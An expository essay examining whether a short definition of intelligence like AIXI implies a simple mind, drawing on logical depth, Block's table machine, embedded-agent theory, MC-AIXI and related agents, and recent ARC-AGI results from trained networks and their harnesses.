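The experiment is also a weak test of AIXI's prior. Bennett measured a rule's length by the number of statements in it, not by the shortest program on a universal machine, and 16 strings are too few to show much about general learning. Defenders of AIXI would also reject the assumption that all tasks are equally likely, because the universal prior treats some as more likely than others. Bennett replies that any other assumption would imply that the environment favors some goals over others.

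That reply doesn't remove the dependence on language, because weakness is a count of descriptions, and the count changes with the vocabulary. For example, a vocabulary that distinguishes light rain from heavy rain has more descriptions of wet days than one that has only "rain", so rules about wet days gain weakness relative to rules about dry ones. Bennett's upper limit on intelligence therefore applies to one fixed vocabulary at a time.

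Evidence from larger systems is only beginning to appear. *Why the Third Axis Is Freedom* (2026) renames weakness "freedom" and argues that a method called Explorative Modeling increases it. If it does, that would be some evidence at scale for what the paper calls "a fairly obscure theory".

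## Whether a short description means a simple mind

Even if everyone agreed on a reference machine and accepted that AIXI's equation is short, the equation would define only which action to take, not how much processing the agent needs to find it.

### What AIXI would contain

According to Hutter, AIXI has a perfect memory of its history, and its knowledge consists of short programs that model the world. Any categories it has, such as objects or people, are implicit in those programs. Nobody has worked out how long-term or relational memory would emerge from them.

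In one of Hutter's thought experiments, AIXI controls a humanoid robot. Suppose the robot has spent a year among people. Every program still in AIXI's sum must have exactly reproduced that year's camera images and sounds. A short program can do this only by exploiting regularities, such as how cups fall and what a particular neighbour tends to say at breakfast. A program that predicts the neighbour well contains something that works like a model of the neighbour.

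A program that describes a human brain could be surprisingly short. Leuenberger (2017), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, puts the brain's memory capacity at a petabyte or more, and a randomly assembled brain state would need a description of about that size. A brain that really existed has a much shorter description, made up of one program that computes the history of the universe from the laws of physics and another that finds the brain in that history. Leuenberger assumes for simplicity that the universe is deterministic. If chance events shaped its history, the description would also have to include their outcomes.

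AIXI's sum includes programs of this kind that take the robot's actions as input. One of them would predict the neighbour's next remark by computing everything that has happened up to breakfast, including the life of everyone who ever lived. The sum also includes countless programs that match the past year and then predict nonsense.

### One rule or many specialists

AIXI's equation is a short rule for using a vast collection of special-purpose models, which is the basis for the argument that AIXI isn't simple. *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?*, an essay on LessWrong, calls general intelligence compact if it isn't a collection of many narrow problem-solvers. By this definition AIXI is not compact, even if its Kolmogorov complexity is low.

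The usual reply is that nobody has to design the collection. In the discussion under a related post, *Is General Intelligence Simple?*, one commenter suggested that the world has simple underlying principles, but historical accidents make different parts of it reflect them differently. The commenter thought the best way to deal with such a world might be a general method for learning specialised methods. The post's author answered that a collection of specialists could also produce new specialists as it needed them. The two sides agree on most of how such a system would work, and differ mainly on whether to count the specialists as part of the intelligence or as its products.

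AIXI doesn't fit either description well. It never builds a specialist, because all the programs are in the sum from the first cycle and experience only removes them. The programs don't cooperate either, since none reads another's output and AIXI just adds up their weights. In a brain, the specialised parts pass information back and forth while the brain is choosing. AIXI's intricate organisation is inside individual programs, where the models of the cup, the light and the neighbour have to interact to print a single stream of images. The part of AIXI that chooses actions is the same in a world of people as in a world with two buttons.

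So AIXI would contain a great deal of organisation if it ran, but nearly all of it would be in its models of the world. Whether that makes AIXI's mind complex depends on whether a mind includes everything it models.

### Logical depth

Kolmogorov complexity doesn't account for running time. Legg and Hutter remark that people wouldn't usually call a very short but enormously slow algorithm particularly simple. The physicist Charles Bennett (not Michael Timothy Bennett, who argues that complexity is an illusion) proposed *logical depth* as a measure that includes running time.

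Antunes, Souto and colleagues (2013), in *On the Logical Depth Function and the Running Time of Shortest Programs*, define it in terms of programs that are nearly as short as possible. In symbols, for an object x and an allowance of b bits:

depth(x, b) = min { running time of p : U(p) = x and length(p) ≤ K(x) + b }

The allowance matters because the shortest program might be only one bit shorter than another and take a trillion times as long to run. A million zeros are shallow, since a short loop prints them quickly. A million coin flips are shallow too, because the shortest program contains the flips and only has to copy them out. Shannon's dictionary of chess moves is probably deep, because a program that skipped the immense search would have to contain much of the dictionary.

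In *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?*, Charles Bennett (2012) treats the shortest program for an object as the most plausible explanation of how it arose. The program's running time, which measures the object's depth, is then the length of its most plausible history. Even a single DNA molecule is deep, because it contains evidence of a long evolution. If a simple number generator had replaced every chance event in the Earth's history, the resulting plants and animals would have very little Kolmogorov complexity but about the same depth as real ones. Calling them simple because a short program produced them would ignore the billions of years of computation it took.

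Charles Bennett also proved the *slow growth law*, that a fast process can't turn a shallow object into a deep one, except by an unlikely accident. Sterile broth won't quickly produce a first bacterium, but a single bacterium added to the broth can quickly fill it with bacteria, because copying something deep is easy.

AIXI's equation is shallow, since anyone can write it down in a minute. Charles Bennett calls an object *ambitious* if it starts a long computation that eventually stops, but contains no evidence that anyone has done the computation. The program for AIXItl is ambitious. AIXI's equation calls for a computation that never finishes, so it is more like Chaitin's number *omega*, the probability that a universal machine running random bits will stop. The first 1,000 binary digits of omega would be enough to determine which programs of up to 1,000 bits ever stop. To use them, you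 would run all programs in parallel until the combined weight of those that had stopped matched the digits, which would take unimaginably long. The digits encode a huge number of answers in a small space, but extracting those answers takes as much work as finding them from scratch.

Depth reflects how much work it takes to make an object, not how organised the object is internally. If a program scrambles a million zeros with a good cipher a trillion times, the result is probably deep, because nobody knows a shortcut, but it is still a jumble of digits. An object that took a great deal of work to make can also be trivial to use.

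### A machine that answers from a table

The philosopher Ned Block describes a machine of this kind in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He argues against the view that a system has conversational intelligence if it can respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. This view grew out of Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

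People can type only finitely many different conversations in an hour. Block imagines programmers listing every one in which one side responds sensibly, perhaps by working out what his Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and types the next line. When the judge replies, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on. Block says the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", even though it responds sensibly to everything.

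Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a doctrine he calls *psychologism*. The processing doesn't have to resemble ours, and he would count Martians as intelligent even if their psychology were very different. He rules out only certain kinds of processing, and he admits that he can't say exactly what "richness" the table machine lacks.

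In one of Block's examples, a man called Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other, which makes him seem to be a genius. The table machine similarly echoes its programmers. But Block says the machine would be just as unintelligent even if a cosmic accident had produced the table, because looking up a line is such an elementary process.

Legg and Hutter reply that how an agent works inside doesn't matter to their definition. They call their approach "unabashedly functional", and an agent with a very high score can deal with a wide range of environments whether it uses a clever algorithm or a gigantic table. They apply the same reasoning to efficiency. A rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they argue, would not be more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. In *Behaviorism and psychologism*, by contrast,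 the philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami accepts that the machine lacks intelligence, but he argues that the evidence for this is its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processing.

Block's argument seems sound. Someone who found out that a friend's replies had all come from a list could reasonably stop crediting the friend with having thought of them. But it is unclear whether AIXI counts as intelligent under psychologism. Its rule for adding up the weights and picking the largest total is simple, like table look-up, but the programs it runs can be as complex as anything in a human head.

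### Aaronson and the size of the table

To the objection that the table is impossibly large, Block answers that his argument requires only that the machine be logically possible. There are about 10^30 grammatical sentences of 20 words. If 10^15 of them make sense and an hour's conversation has 100 sentences, there are 10^1500 possible conversations. A branching table with one reply for each thing the judge might say is smaller, but if the judge types half the sentences, it still has about 10^750 branches. Even in a tiny world with four possible percepts, there are 4^20, or about 10^12, histories after 20 cycles, and a table needs an entry for each.

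The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), thinks the size of the table deserves more attention. He assumes, generously, that two people exchange at most 10^20 bits before one is convinced that the other is conscious. A table covering every such exchange is finite, so nothing in the theory of computability prevents a computer from passing Turing's test. Someone who thinks a computer can't pass has to argue that passing would take too much time, memory or code. Aaronson says there is no compelling evidence for the speculation that no program could do much better than the table. Large language models now hold long, sensible conversations and fit on a few disks, so that speculation was wrong at least for ordinary conversation.

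Aaronson also describes other writers' reply to a related argument by the philosopher John Searle. They reply that the table is a fiction that wouldn't fit in the observable universe. If a compact, efficient program passed the test, they argue, we would have to explain how it managed with so little, and the explanation would have to include abstract concepts and abilities to learn and reason. Aaronson finds this "extremely interesting" because it would make the difference between polynomial and exponential growth matter to the nature of minds, but he declines to endorse it.

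The reply works only if the program is both compact and quick, as AIXI shows. A program with unlimited time to try everything can be compact without containing any concepts of its own, and one with unlimited memory can be quick without them. A brain has limited time and memory, so good behaviour is much stronger evidence of internal organisation in a brain than in either of those programs.

| | Description | Choosing an action | Internal organisation |
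|---|---|---|---|
| Block's table | About 10^750 branches in usable form | One look-up | Almost none |
| AIXI | One line and a reference machine | No computer can finish | Elementary rule, with models of any intricacy |
| Human brain | Up to 750 megabytes of DNA, plus years of experience | A fraction of a second | Many specialised parts that interact |

Like the chess dictionary, Block's table has a much shorter description than its size suggests, because a short program could produce it by simulating Aunt Bertha in every possible conversation. Legg and Hutter report a proposal that Turing's test also require an intelligent machine to have a compressed representation of its subject. This requirement would rule out Block's machine, which stores the table in full, but not AIXI.

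Block anticipated the appeal to efficiency. He points out that anyone who adds "without an exponential search" to the definition of intelligence has accepted psychologism, because that condition concerns what happens inside the system. He also describes a machine that would meet the condition. It computes the paths of all the particles in your body and does whatever you would do. Block thinks that when you are doing philosophy, the machine behaves as you do but does no philosophy itself, though he says his argument for this is incomplete.

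This example is less convincing than the table. A particle-by-particle simulation of a brain has a part corresponding to each neuron, and these parts affect one another in the same pattern as the neurons do. Block says elsewhere in the paper that a symbol-manipulating system can be intelligent if the causal relations among its states mirror those among our mental states. A detailed enough simulation might meet that standard. This matters for AIXI because some of the programs in its sum simulate people this way.

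### An agent outside its world

AIXI's models can include everyone except AIXI itself. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* compares AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't expect the game to rewrite the player's mind. Every program in the equation receives AIXI's actions as input from outside. A robot controlled by AIXI could learn that cutting a lamp's cable makes the lamp go dark. But no program represents cutting the robot's own power cable as something that changes how AIXI chooses, because none of them computes AIXI's choices.

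Considering more computable programs wouldn't fix this, because AIXI is incomputable and so can't be among its own hypotheses. AIXItl and the Gödel machine are computable, but according to *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012), neither can predict that someone else will modify its code. An agent that doesn't recognise this possibility may take serious risks with its hardware. Memory raises a similar problem. AIXI never forgets or misremembers, but a real agent's memory is part of the world. *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, also by Orseau and Ring, examines what follows if the world can alter that memory.

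In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), an interview with the AI research institute MIRI, Orseau says that people who work with robots were well aware of all this. But as far as he and Ring knew, nobody had turned it into a formal framework.

### Space-time embedded agents

Orseau and Ring embed the agent in its environment in two steps. The environment can read and overwrite the code and memory of a *space-embedded* agent. In each cycle, the agent proposes the next version of itself, and the environment returns the version that will run, which may be different. A separate device still does the agent's computing. A *space-time embedded* agent has no separate device, and the environment computes the agent along with everything else.

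The best agent is then the starting program, of at most l bits, with the highest value V, where

V(h) = Σ_s ρ(s | h) × [γ × u(h, s) + V(h, s)]

Here h is the history of the block of memory that began as the agent, and s is the next state of that block. The probability of s given h is ρ, the utility of the result is u, and γ sets how much the current cycle counts. Unlike AIXI's equation, this one has no maximum for each cycle. The programmers choose only the starting program, and the laws of the world determine what happens afterwards. The limit l is necessary because the best starting program might otherwise be infinitely long.

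Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life. The agent starts as a square of cells that includes a pattern called its heart, and the utility is 1 while the heart stays intact. Moving patterns called gliders may arrive from outside and destroy it. The best starting square is the one whose heart survives longest on average. If the square is large enough, the agent may have to learn about gliders and avoid them in sophisticated ways. After a few steps, the boundary between the agent and the rest of the grid may no longer be clear.

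The definition is about as short as AIXI's, but its solution is a finite program that runs in the world it was chosen for. If l is a billion, that program can have a billion bits of specialised machinery. So a one-line definition could have a very complicated mind as its solution, with the complexity in the agent itself and not only in its models. The equation doesn't help find that program, and it requires a good estimate of ρ, which is in effect a theory of the universe. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* adds that the framework assumes so little that it may not be a useful theory of intelligence.

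### Predicting oneself

A less drastic approach keeps most of AIXI but has the agent predict its own actions as well as its percepts. The simplest version, *joint AIXI*, applies the universal prior to both as one long sequence. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* shows that this can go wrong even in a trivial world where pressing 1 always earns a coin and pressing 0 never does. For some sequences of presses, the agent's predictions never settle on this rule. These sequences must be incomputable, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever produce one. Rescaling the predicted probabilities so that they add up to 1 solves the problem in deterministic worlds.

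Another variant, *Self-AIXI*, is uncertain about its own policy and plans only one step ahead. It chooses the action that looks best given what it expects itself to do afterwards. Its self-model replaces AIXI's long alternation of maxima and sums, so adding a self-model doesn't always make an agent more elaborate overall.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* develops self-prediction for worlds with several agents. Its ideal agent weighs whole universes, each containing the agent, by the length of their descriptions. To predict another agent accurately, it has to account for that agent's predictions of it, which leads to an endless regress. The framework makes the agents' predictions of one another consistent with reflective oracles, which reflective AIXI also uses.

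The agent can then use what it knows about itself as evidence about other agents. A universe with two copies of a million-bit program takes little more than a million bits to describe, while one with two particular unrelated programs of that length may take two million. The prior therefore gives each universe with two copies far more weight than any single universe with such an unrelated pair, so the agent expects similar agents to behave similarly.

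This can change what the agent does. Suppose two agents each choose whether to cooperate. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 5. An agent that treats its choice as independent of the other's will refuse, since refusing earns more points whatever the other does. An embedded agent that gives probability p to the other making the same choice expects 3p points from cooperating and 5 − 4p from refusing, so it cooperates if p is above 5/7. Many decision theorists reject this reasoning, because one agent's choice doesn't cause the other's. This disagreement about how to choose arises only for an agent that has some model of itself.

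Some agents that are part of their world may not need a self-model. Orseau and Ring say that their best agent "may, or may not, deal with self reference", depending on what works in its environment. A patch of cells that only has to dodge gliders might do well with a few reflexes. An agent that has to protect its hardware, improve its code or bargain with similar agents has much more use for a self-model.

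A self-model also need not make the agent's description much longer, because a program can contain instructions for reproducing its own code. But if an agent ran an exact copy of itself to predict its next choice, the prediction would usually take as long as making the choice. With limited time, the agent needs a rougher model that leaves out most of the agent's detail and has to be corrected as the agent changes. The need for this extra part is a good reason to expect more internal organisation in capable embedded agents, though not necessarily a long description.

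### Self-awareness and consciousness

AIXI can't have an exact model of itself, but some of its programs could describe an agent that behaves roughly like AIXI, so Hutter's question of whether AIXI is self-aware remains open. He also leaves open whether an agent like AIXI could learn to preserve itself or would need some of that ability from the start. But he thinks a robot with an AIXI brain would need a teacher at first, because otherwise it would run out of battery.

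Hutter says it is unclear whether anyone can ever say anything rigorous about consciousness in AIXI or other AIs, and leaves the matter to philosophers. Legg and Hutter regard consciousness as relevant to their measure only if it affects performance. For example, they say that if someone proved an upper limit on the scores of feasible machines and humans exceeded it, humans would have to contain some incomputable element, which might be consciousness. They know of no such limit.

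If consciousness depends only on behaviour, then AIXI and a table of its actions are either both conscious or both not. If it depends on inner processing, then whether the simulated people in AIXI's programs are conscious is a separate question from whether AIXI is. Computing AIXI's next action would create a great many conscious people if a detailed simulation of a person is conscious, whether or not AIXI was conscious too.

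## What programs built on simple principles have achieved

Nobody can run AIXI, but researchers have run several programs built on the same principles. If intelligence is simple at root, a short general program should become more capable as it gets more computing power, without anyone adding code for each new task. The programs closest to AIXI have mastered only simple games. Large neural networks have achieved much more with a short training rule, but they contain billions of learned numbers, so people disagree about what their success shows.

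### The first version of AIXI that could run

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2011) presents MC-AIXI, the first approximation to AIXI that an ordinary computer could run. Like AIXI, MC-AIXI learns and plans, but it does both with methods that need much less computation.

AIXI learns by adding up the weights of all the programs that fit its history. Instead of programs, MC-AIXI uses *prediction suffix trees*, which predict the next bit of experience from the most recent bits. One tree ignores the recent bits and only counts how often 0 and 1 have occurred. Another uses the last bit, keeping separate counts for what follows a 0 and what follows a 1. Larger trees use bits from further back but start with less weight, so MC-AIXI still favors simpler models of the world.

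There are 2 trees that look back at most one bit, 5 that look back at most two, and 26 that look back at most three. For ten bits there are more than 10^180. *Context tree weighting*, a data compression method from 1995, finds the exact weighted total without listing the trees, because they share most of their parts. For each pattern of recent bits, it calculates

P = ½ × P_stop + ½ × P_0 × P_1

P_stop is the probability of the bits that have followed this pattern, assuming that looking further back makes no difference. P_0 and P_1 come from the same calculation for the two patterns one bit longer. A new bit changes only the patterns that match recent history, so a memory of 64 bits takes 65 small updates per bit.

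Suppose the memory is one bit and the data is 010101010. Each tree estimates the chance of a 1 as (1s so far + ½) / (bits so far + 1), counting only bits that followed the same pattern. The tree that doesn't use the previous bit gives the last eight bits a probability of about 0.001, and the tree that does gives them about 0.075. They started with equal weights, so the second tree now has 70 times the weight of the first. The weighted average of their predictions gives the correct next bit, 1, a probability of 89%.

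For planning, MC-AIXI samples possible futures instead of working through all of them:

1. It follows the actions that have looked best so far, while sometimes trying others.
2. When it reaches a future it hasn't considered, it adds that future to its search tree.
3. It continues with random actions and responses drawn from the learned model, up to a fixed number of cycles ahead.
4. It uses the total reward to update its estimate for every action along the way.

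In noughts and crosses, MC-AIXI records each cycle in 25 bits and plans nine cycles ahead, which allows more than 10^67 combinations of bits. It played almost as well as possible by sampling 2,500 possible futures before each move, which took about four seconds.

### How well MC-AIXI played

MC-AIXI began learning each game without knowing its rules. In noughts and crosses, a win earned 2 points, a draw 1, a loss −2 and an illegal move −3. After 500,000 cycles, MC-AIXI averaged 0.60 points per cycle against an opponent who moved at random. An agent that won every game in three moves, the fewest possible, would average 0.67.

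In Kuhn poker, which uses three cards, MC-AIXI averaged 0.06 per round against an opponent using a game-theoretically optimal strategy. The most anyone can average against that opponent is 1/18, or about 0.056, so MC-AIXI's score was optimal to within rounding. But it needed five million cycles to reach that score, which is a lot of experience for such a small game.

The hardest test was a version of Pacman in which the agent can't see the maze. It senses the walls next to it, whether a ghost or food is in its line of sight, and whether it smells food nearby. Nobody knows the best possible score. MC-AIXI learned to avoid walls, find food and run away from ghosts, but not to chase ghosts after eating a power pill. It could hardly have learned a map of the maze, because its 96-bit memory covered fewer than four cycles.

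Most of these tasks needed little planning. Veness and colleagues also tried a simpler planner that averaged random futures after each possible first action, and it did about as well as MC-AIXI on most of the eight tasks compared. The main exception was a puzzle with gold behind one door and a tiger behind another. The agent has to listen for the tiger while sitting down, then stand up and open a door. MC-AIXI averaged a reward of 3.97 per cycle, while the simpler planner averaged −0.97.

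AIXI has no separate rule for exploration, but MC-AIXI needed one. While learning, it acted randomly nearly all the time at first, then less and less often.

Veness and colleagues called their tests "toy problem domains", and more computing power alone wouldn't take MC-AIXI far beyond them. They prove that the agent predicts well if some tree in its collection describes the world well. But no tree of manageable size describes most of the world. A tree can't represent a shape independently of its position, so it needs a separate branch for each position, and the agent has to gather data for each branch separately. A single image of 100 black-or-white pixels would exceed the agent's memory for any of these games. Each extra bit of history can double the number of branches, so the agent soon has too little experience to learn from, however fast the computer is.

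### Replacing planning with prediction

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, searches ahead and trains a neural network to predict the moves its search would choose, so the network gradually takes over part of the planning. *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, by Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2023), takes this idea further. It introduces Self-AIXI, an agent that uses a model of its own behavior instead of a long search.

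Catt and colleagues announced a proof that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI and therefore reaches the maximum Legg-Hutter intelligence. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) points out that the proof assumes Self-AIXI's own policy is among the policies it considers, but doesn't construct a set of policies that includes it. Such a set is hard to construct because changing the set also changes Self-AIXI's policy. The 2025 paper constructs one using a reflective oracle.

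*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* shows that a badly chosen reference machine can prevent Self-AIXI from converging to AIXI. A simple example shows how a self-model can go wrong. Suppose pressing up always earns a tenth of a coin, and pressing down twice in a row earns a full coin. An agent that is nearly certain it will press up next time sees no point in pressing down now, so it presses up, which confirms its prediction. AIXI would consider both presses together and, if it knew how the rewards worked, would press down twice.

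AIQI, Kim's agent without a model of its environment, predicts the total reward that each possible action will bring over a fixed number of cycles, based on what followed its earlier actions. It usually takes the action with the highest predicted total and otherwise acts at random. It has to wait to find out whether a prediction was right. If each cycle of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.95, for example, the agent must wait 90 cycles to know an action's total to within 1% of the largest possible value.

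Kim's proof that AIQI eventually comes close to optimal needs the random actions, because Lattimore and Hutter showed that no agent without randomness, including AIXI, can keep its shortfall below a quarter of the maximum in every computable environment. AIQI therefore has to keep taking random actions forever, however dangerous they are. The proof also requires a *grain of truth*, meaning that AIQI's predictor must give some weight to the pattern of rewards that AIQI's behaviour actually produces. Kim uses the same method to prove that Self-AIXI can come close to optimal without the assumptions Catt and colleagues made.

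In both agents, a good enough predictor replaces most of the planning, so an ideal agent needs even fewer parts than AIXI has. It is still no easier to run, because no program can compute a universal predictor exactly.

### Training networks on random programs

One way around this is to train a neural network to imitate universal prediction. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues ran random programs on a universal machine and trained networks to predict the next symbol of the output.

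The method works because the training penalty is lowest, on average, when the network's probabilities match how often each symbol actually comes next. The penalty for each symbol is −log₂ of the probability the network gave it. Suppose 90% of the outputs that begin with 0101 continue with a 0. A network that gives 0 a probability of 0.5 has an average penalty of 1 bit, and one that gives it a probability of 0.9 has an average penalty of 0.47 bits, the lowest possible. A network with the lowest possible penalty everywhere would reproduce the universal prior's predictions, except for programs that take too long to run. In the experiments, larger networks did better, and some of what they learned carried over to other kinds of sequence.

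According to Genewein and colleagues, this recipe could in principle reach the universal limit. In practice, however, useful long programs almost never turn up by chance. Genewein and colleagues suggest instead collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources. Large language models, which train on much of the internet, do roughly this.

### A small program for visual puzzles

AlexNot, a program without neural networks, is a more direct test of what short programs and search can do. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), Case and Danger tried it on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change. The solver has to work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, and people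 typically spend about two minutes on each.

AlexNot searches for a program that turns each "before" grid into its "after" grid. It selects programs that compress the examples well, meaning that they are short and make few errors. It repeatedly varies the most promising ones, much as evolution does, instead of trying every program in order of length.

AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public puzzles, equivalent to 16 out of 120. This is about as good as the third-best entry in the 2025 competition. The top three entries scored 24.0%, 16.5% and 12.6% on a private set of puzzles, according to ARC Prize, the organisation behind the tests. AlexNot used only 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle, which cost less than a hundredth of a cent. When Case and Danger combined it with the 2025 winner, a neural network, the combined system scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard.

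AlexNot's score also depends on pattern matchers that Case and Danger wrote by hand to suggest promising programs. The matchers are based on concepts that nearly all people share, such as movement, counting, and whether two things are the same. The puzzle designers deliberately built their rules from the same concepts, so the matchers give AlexNot much of the background knowledge that the puzzles require. Its score therefore doesn't show how well the search would do without them. Case and Danger count pattern matching as one of their three principles, alongside compression and search.

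Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small neural network from scratch in an hour and a half, using only about a thousand puzzles. It scored 7% on ARC-AGI-2. AlexNot's lead over this network may come partly from its built-in concepts, but the comparison is rough because the two programs differ in almost every other way.

### Large trained networks

By late 2026, much larger networks had nearly solved these puzzles. Four teams passed 85% on the private set, and the best reached 91.25% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard using a language model with 176 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

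The basic training rule is short. The network reads some text and gives a probability to every possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. The training program then changes every weight slightly:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope

The penalty is again minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave the actual next token. The slope is the rate at which that penalty would rise if the weight increased. The program repeats this for trillions of tokens. A later stage, reinforcement learning, makes the network more likely to produce outputs that earn a reward, such as code that passes its tests. A minimal version of the main training program takes only a few hundred lines, none of them specific to grammar, chemistry or chess.

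Networks trained this way can now do work that people once thought needed a human expert. Genewein and colleagues list several examples from 2026. AI systems proved that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe a fluid under an outside force, can become infinite in a finite time. They also produced a computer-checkable proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers. Others translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks and found nearly a thousand security holes in the Linux operating system.

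Progress has also been fast on ARC-AGI-3, where an agent has to play unfamiliar games without being told the rules or the goal. Hutter designed AIXI for a similar situation. The best language models scored 0.51% when the test came out in March 2026. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Faisal reports that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100% in December with a special test setup.

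Genewein and colleagues still consider these networks weak at continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning. But the networks are far more general than MC-AIXI or AlexNet, and they are the best evidence so far of what a short learning rule can do on real hardware.

### Whether the complexity moved into the weights

On one reading, a simple rule is enough. Researchers wrote a general learner and gave it data, and it learned translation, algebra and programming. They didn't have to design a separate mechanism for each, although Minsky's society of mind might have led them to expect that they would. Performance also improves fairly predictably with more parameters, data and computing power.

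On the other reading, the complexity only moved. The training program can't do anything useful until it has produced the weights, and there are a great many of them. At three bits each, 176 billion weights take up about 66 gigabytes, nearly ninety times as much as the human genome. Someone who wanted to specify the finished network would have to supply either the weights or everything that went into making them:

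K(trained network) ≤ length(training program) + K(training data) + length(random choices) + a constant

The training program is short, so if the network really has a long description, most of it must come from the data and the random choices made during training.

The weights are also very hard to explain. The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit, trained small networks on simple algorithmic tasks. Hilton (2026), in *AlgZoo*, reports that the largest one its researchers more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They put substantial effort into another with 432 parameters but didn't fully understand it. A short training rule can therefore produce something obscure even when the task is simple. The result may still not have much internal organisation, because a simple calculation spread messily over 432 numbers could be just as hard to follow.

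Much of this disagreement comes from comparing a learning algorithm with a network that has already been trained. Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so it should be compared with a network's design and training program. The finished network should be compared with an AIXI that has already seen the same data, and specifying that AIXI would take the one-line equation, a reference machine and trillions of tokens of text. The size of a trained network is therefore no evidence against Hutter's claim that ideal intelligence has a short definition. AIXI's short equation also gives no reason to think that a capable agent could do without all that learned knowledge.

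But it is unclear how much of the networks' intelligence comes from the learning rule and how much from the data. People wrote most of the training text, and it contains their arguments, proofs and mistakes. A rule that can extract skills from such text might learn little without it. Vakde's network had little data and scored much lower, but it was also far smaller, so the comparison doesn't show how much the lack of data mattered. AlphaZero is better evidence for the learning rule, because it surpassed every human player without studying any human games. But it had the exact rules of each game and could play itself millions of times, which isn't possible for most real problems.

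### The machinery around the network

The best systems also depend on a lot of software outside the network. In July 2026, Zeng, Wang and colleagues reported in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that their system, Schema, raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the public ARC-AGI-3 games from 13.33% to 95.35% without changing any weights.

Schema has a language model write the rules of each game as a program. It checks the program against everything that has happened so far, has the model revise it when a prediction fails, and uses it to plan the next moves. This is close to AIXI, which also keeps the programs that reproduce its history and plans with them. But AIXI considers all possible programs, which no computer can do, while Schema relies on a trained network to suggest a few good ones. AIXI's equation includes no quick way to find useful long programs,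 and the network's learned weights provide one.

Frieder's system is more complicated. On ARC-AGI-2, several agents write and test programs separately, and another agent inspects and revises their answers. On ARC-AGI-3, each agent keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable code. Other parts shrink the language model to fit the competition's limited hardware, speed up its output and manage its memory. Frieder concludes that there is "no silver bullet" and that top performance comes from many design, inference and training choices that complement one another.

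This supports the view that limited resources force systems to be complex, but mostly for systems that have to run on little computing power. Many of Frieder's components exist because the competition allowed only four modest graphics processors for twelve hours. Someone with more hardware could leave out the parts that shrink the model, but might still need the ones that test ideas and keep notes.

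### What more computing power achieves

Genewein and colleagues, who include Hutter and Legg, expect increasingly capable systems to approach AIXI, the end point of machine intelligence, without ever reaching it. A specialised learner such as a large neural network may do better than AIXI on a particular set of tests, but as the tests cover more of the computable tasks, AIXI eventually does better if it has the same training data. This claim is about performance and leaves open the internal structure of the systems that approach AIXI.

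Genewein and colleagues say that brute-force approximations to AIXI would need very rapidly growing computing power to make steady gains in intelligence. They add that giving a naive search more computing power fails on almost every realistic problem, including chess, and that breakthroughs come from searching more efficiently.

Neural networks benefit much more from extra computing power, but the returns still diminish. Their errors tend to follow a *power law*, so each tenfold increase in computing power reduces the error by about the same percentage. If the exponent is 0.05, for example, ten times the computing power cuts the error by 11%, and halving the error takes about a million times the computing power.

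Better algorithms have therefore mattered as much as bigger computers. Genewein and colleagues estimate three yearly rates of growth over the past decade:

| Source of growth | Per year | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power per dollar | 1.5 times | About 58 times |
| Spending on computers | 2.5 times | About 9,500 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 3 times | About 59,000 times |

On these figures, better algorithms contributed more than either cheaper hardware or higher spending. Genewein and colleagues attribute the gains in efficiency largely to "many incremental changes that stack up", with only a few breakthroughs, such as the *transformer*, the network design behind today's language models. For example, 28 improvements of 4% each in a year would triple efficiency.

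Researchers found most of the improvements one at a time, by experiment, which is a problem for the view that efficient intelligence follows from one principle. But the learner's description could still be short. A thousand improvements of ten lines each would come to 10,000 lines of code, which is well under a megabyte and far smaller than the weights the code produces.
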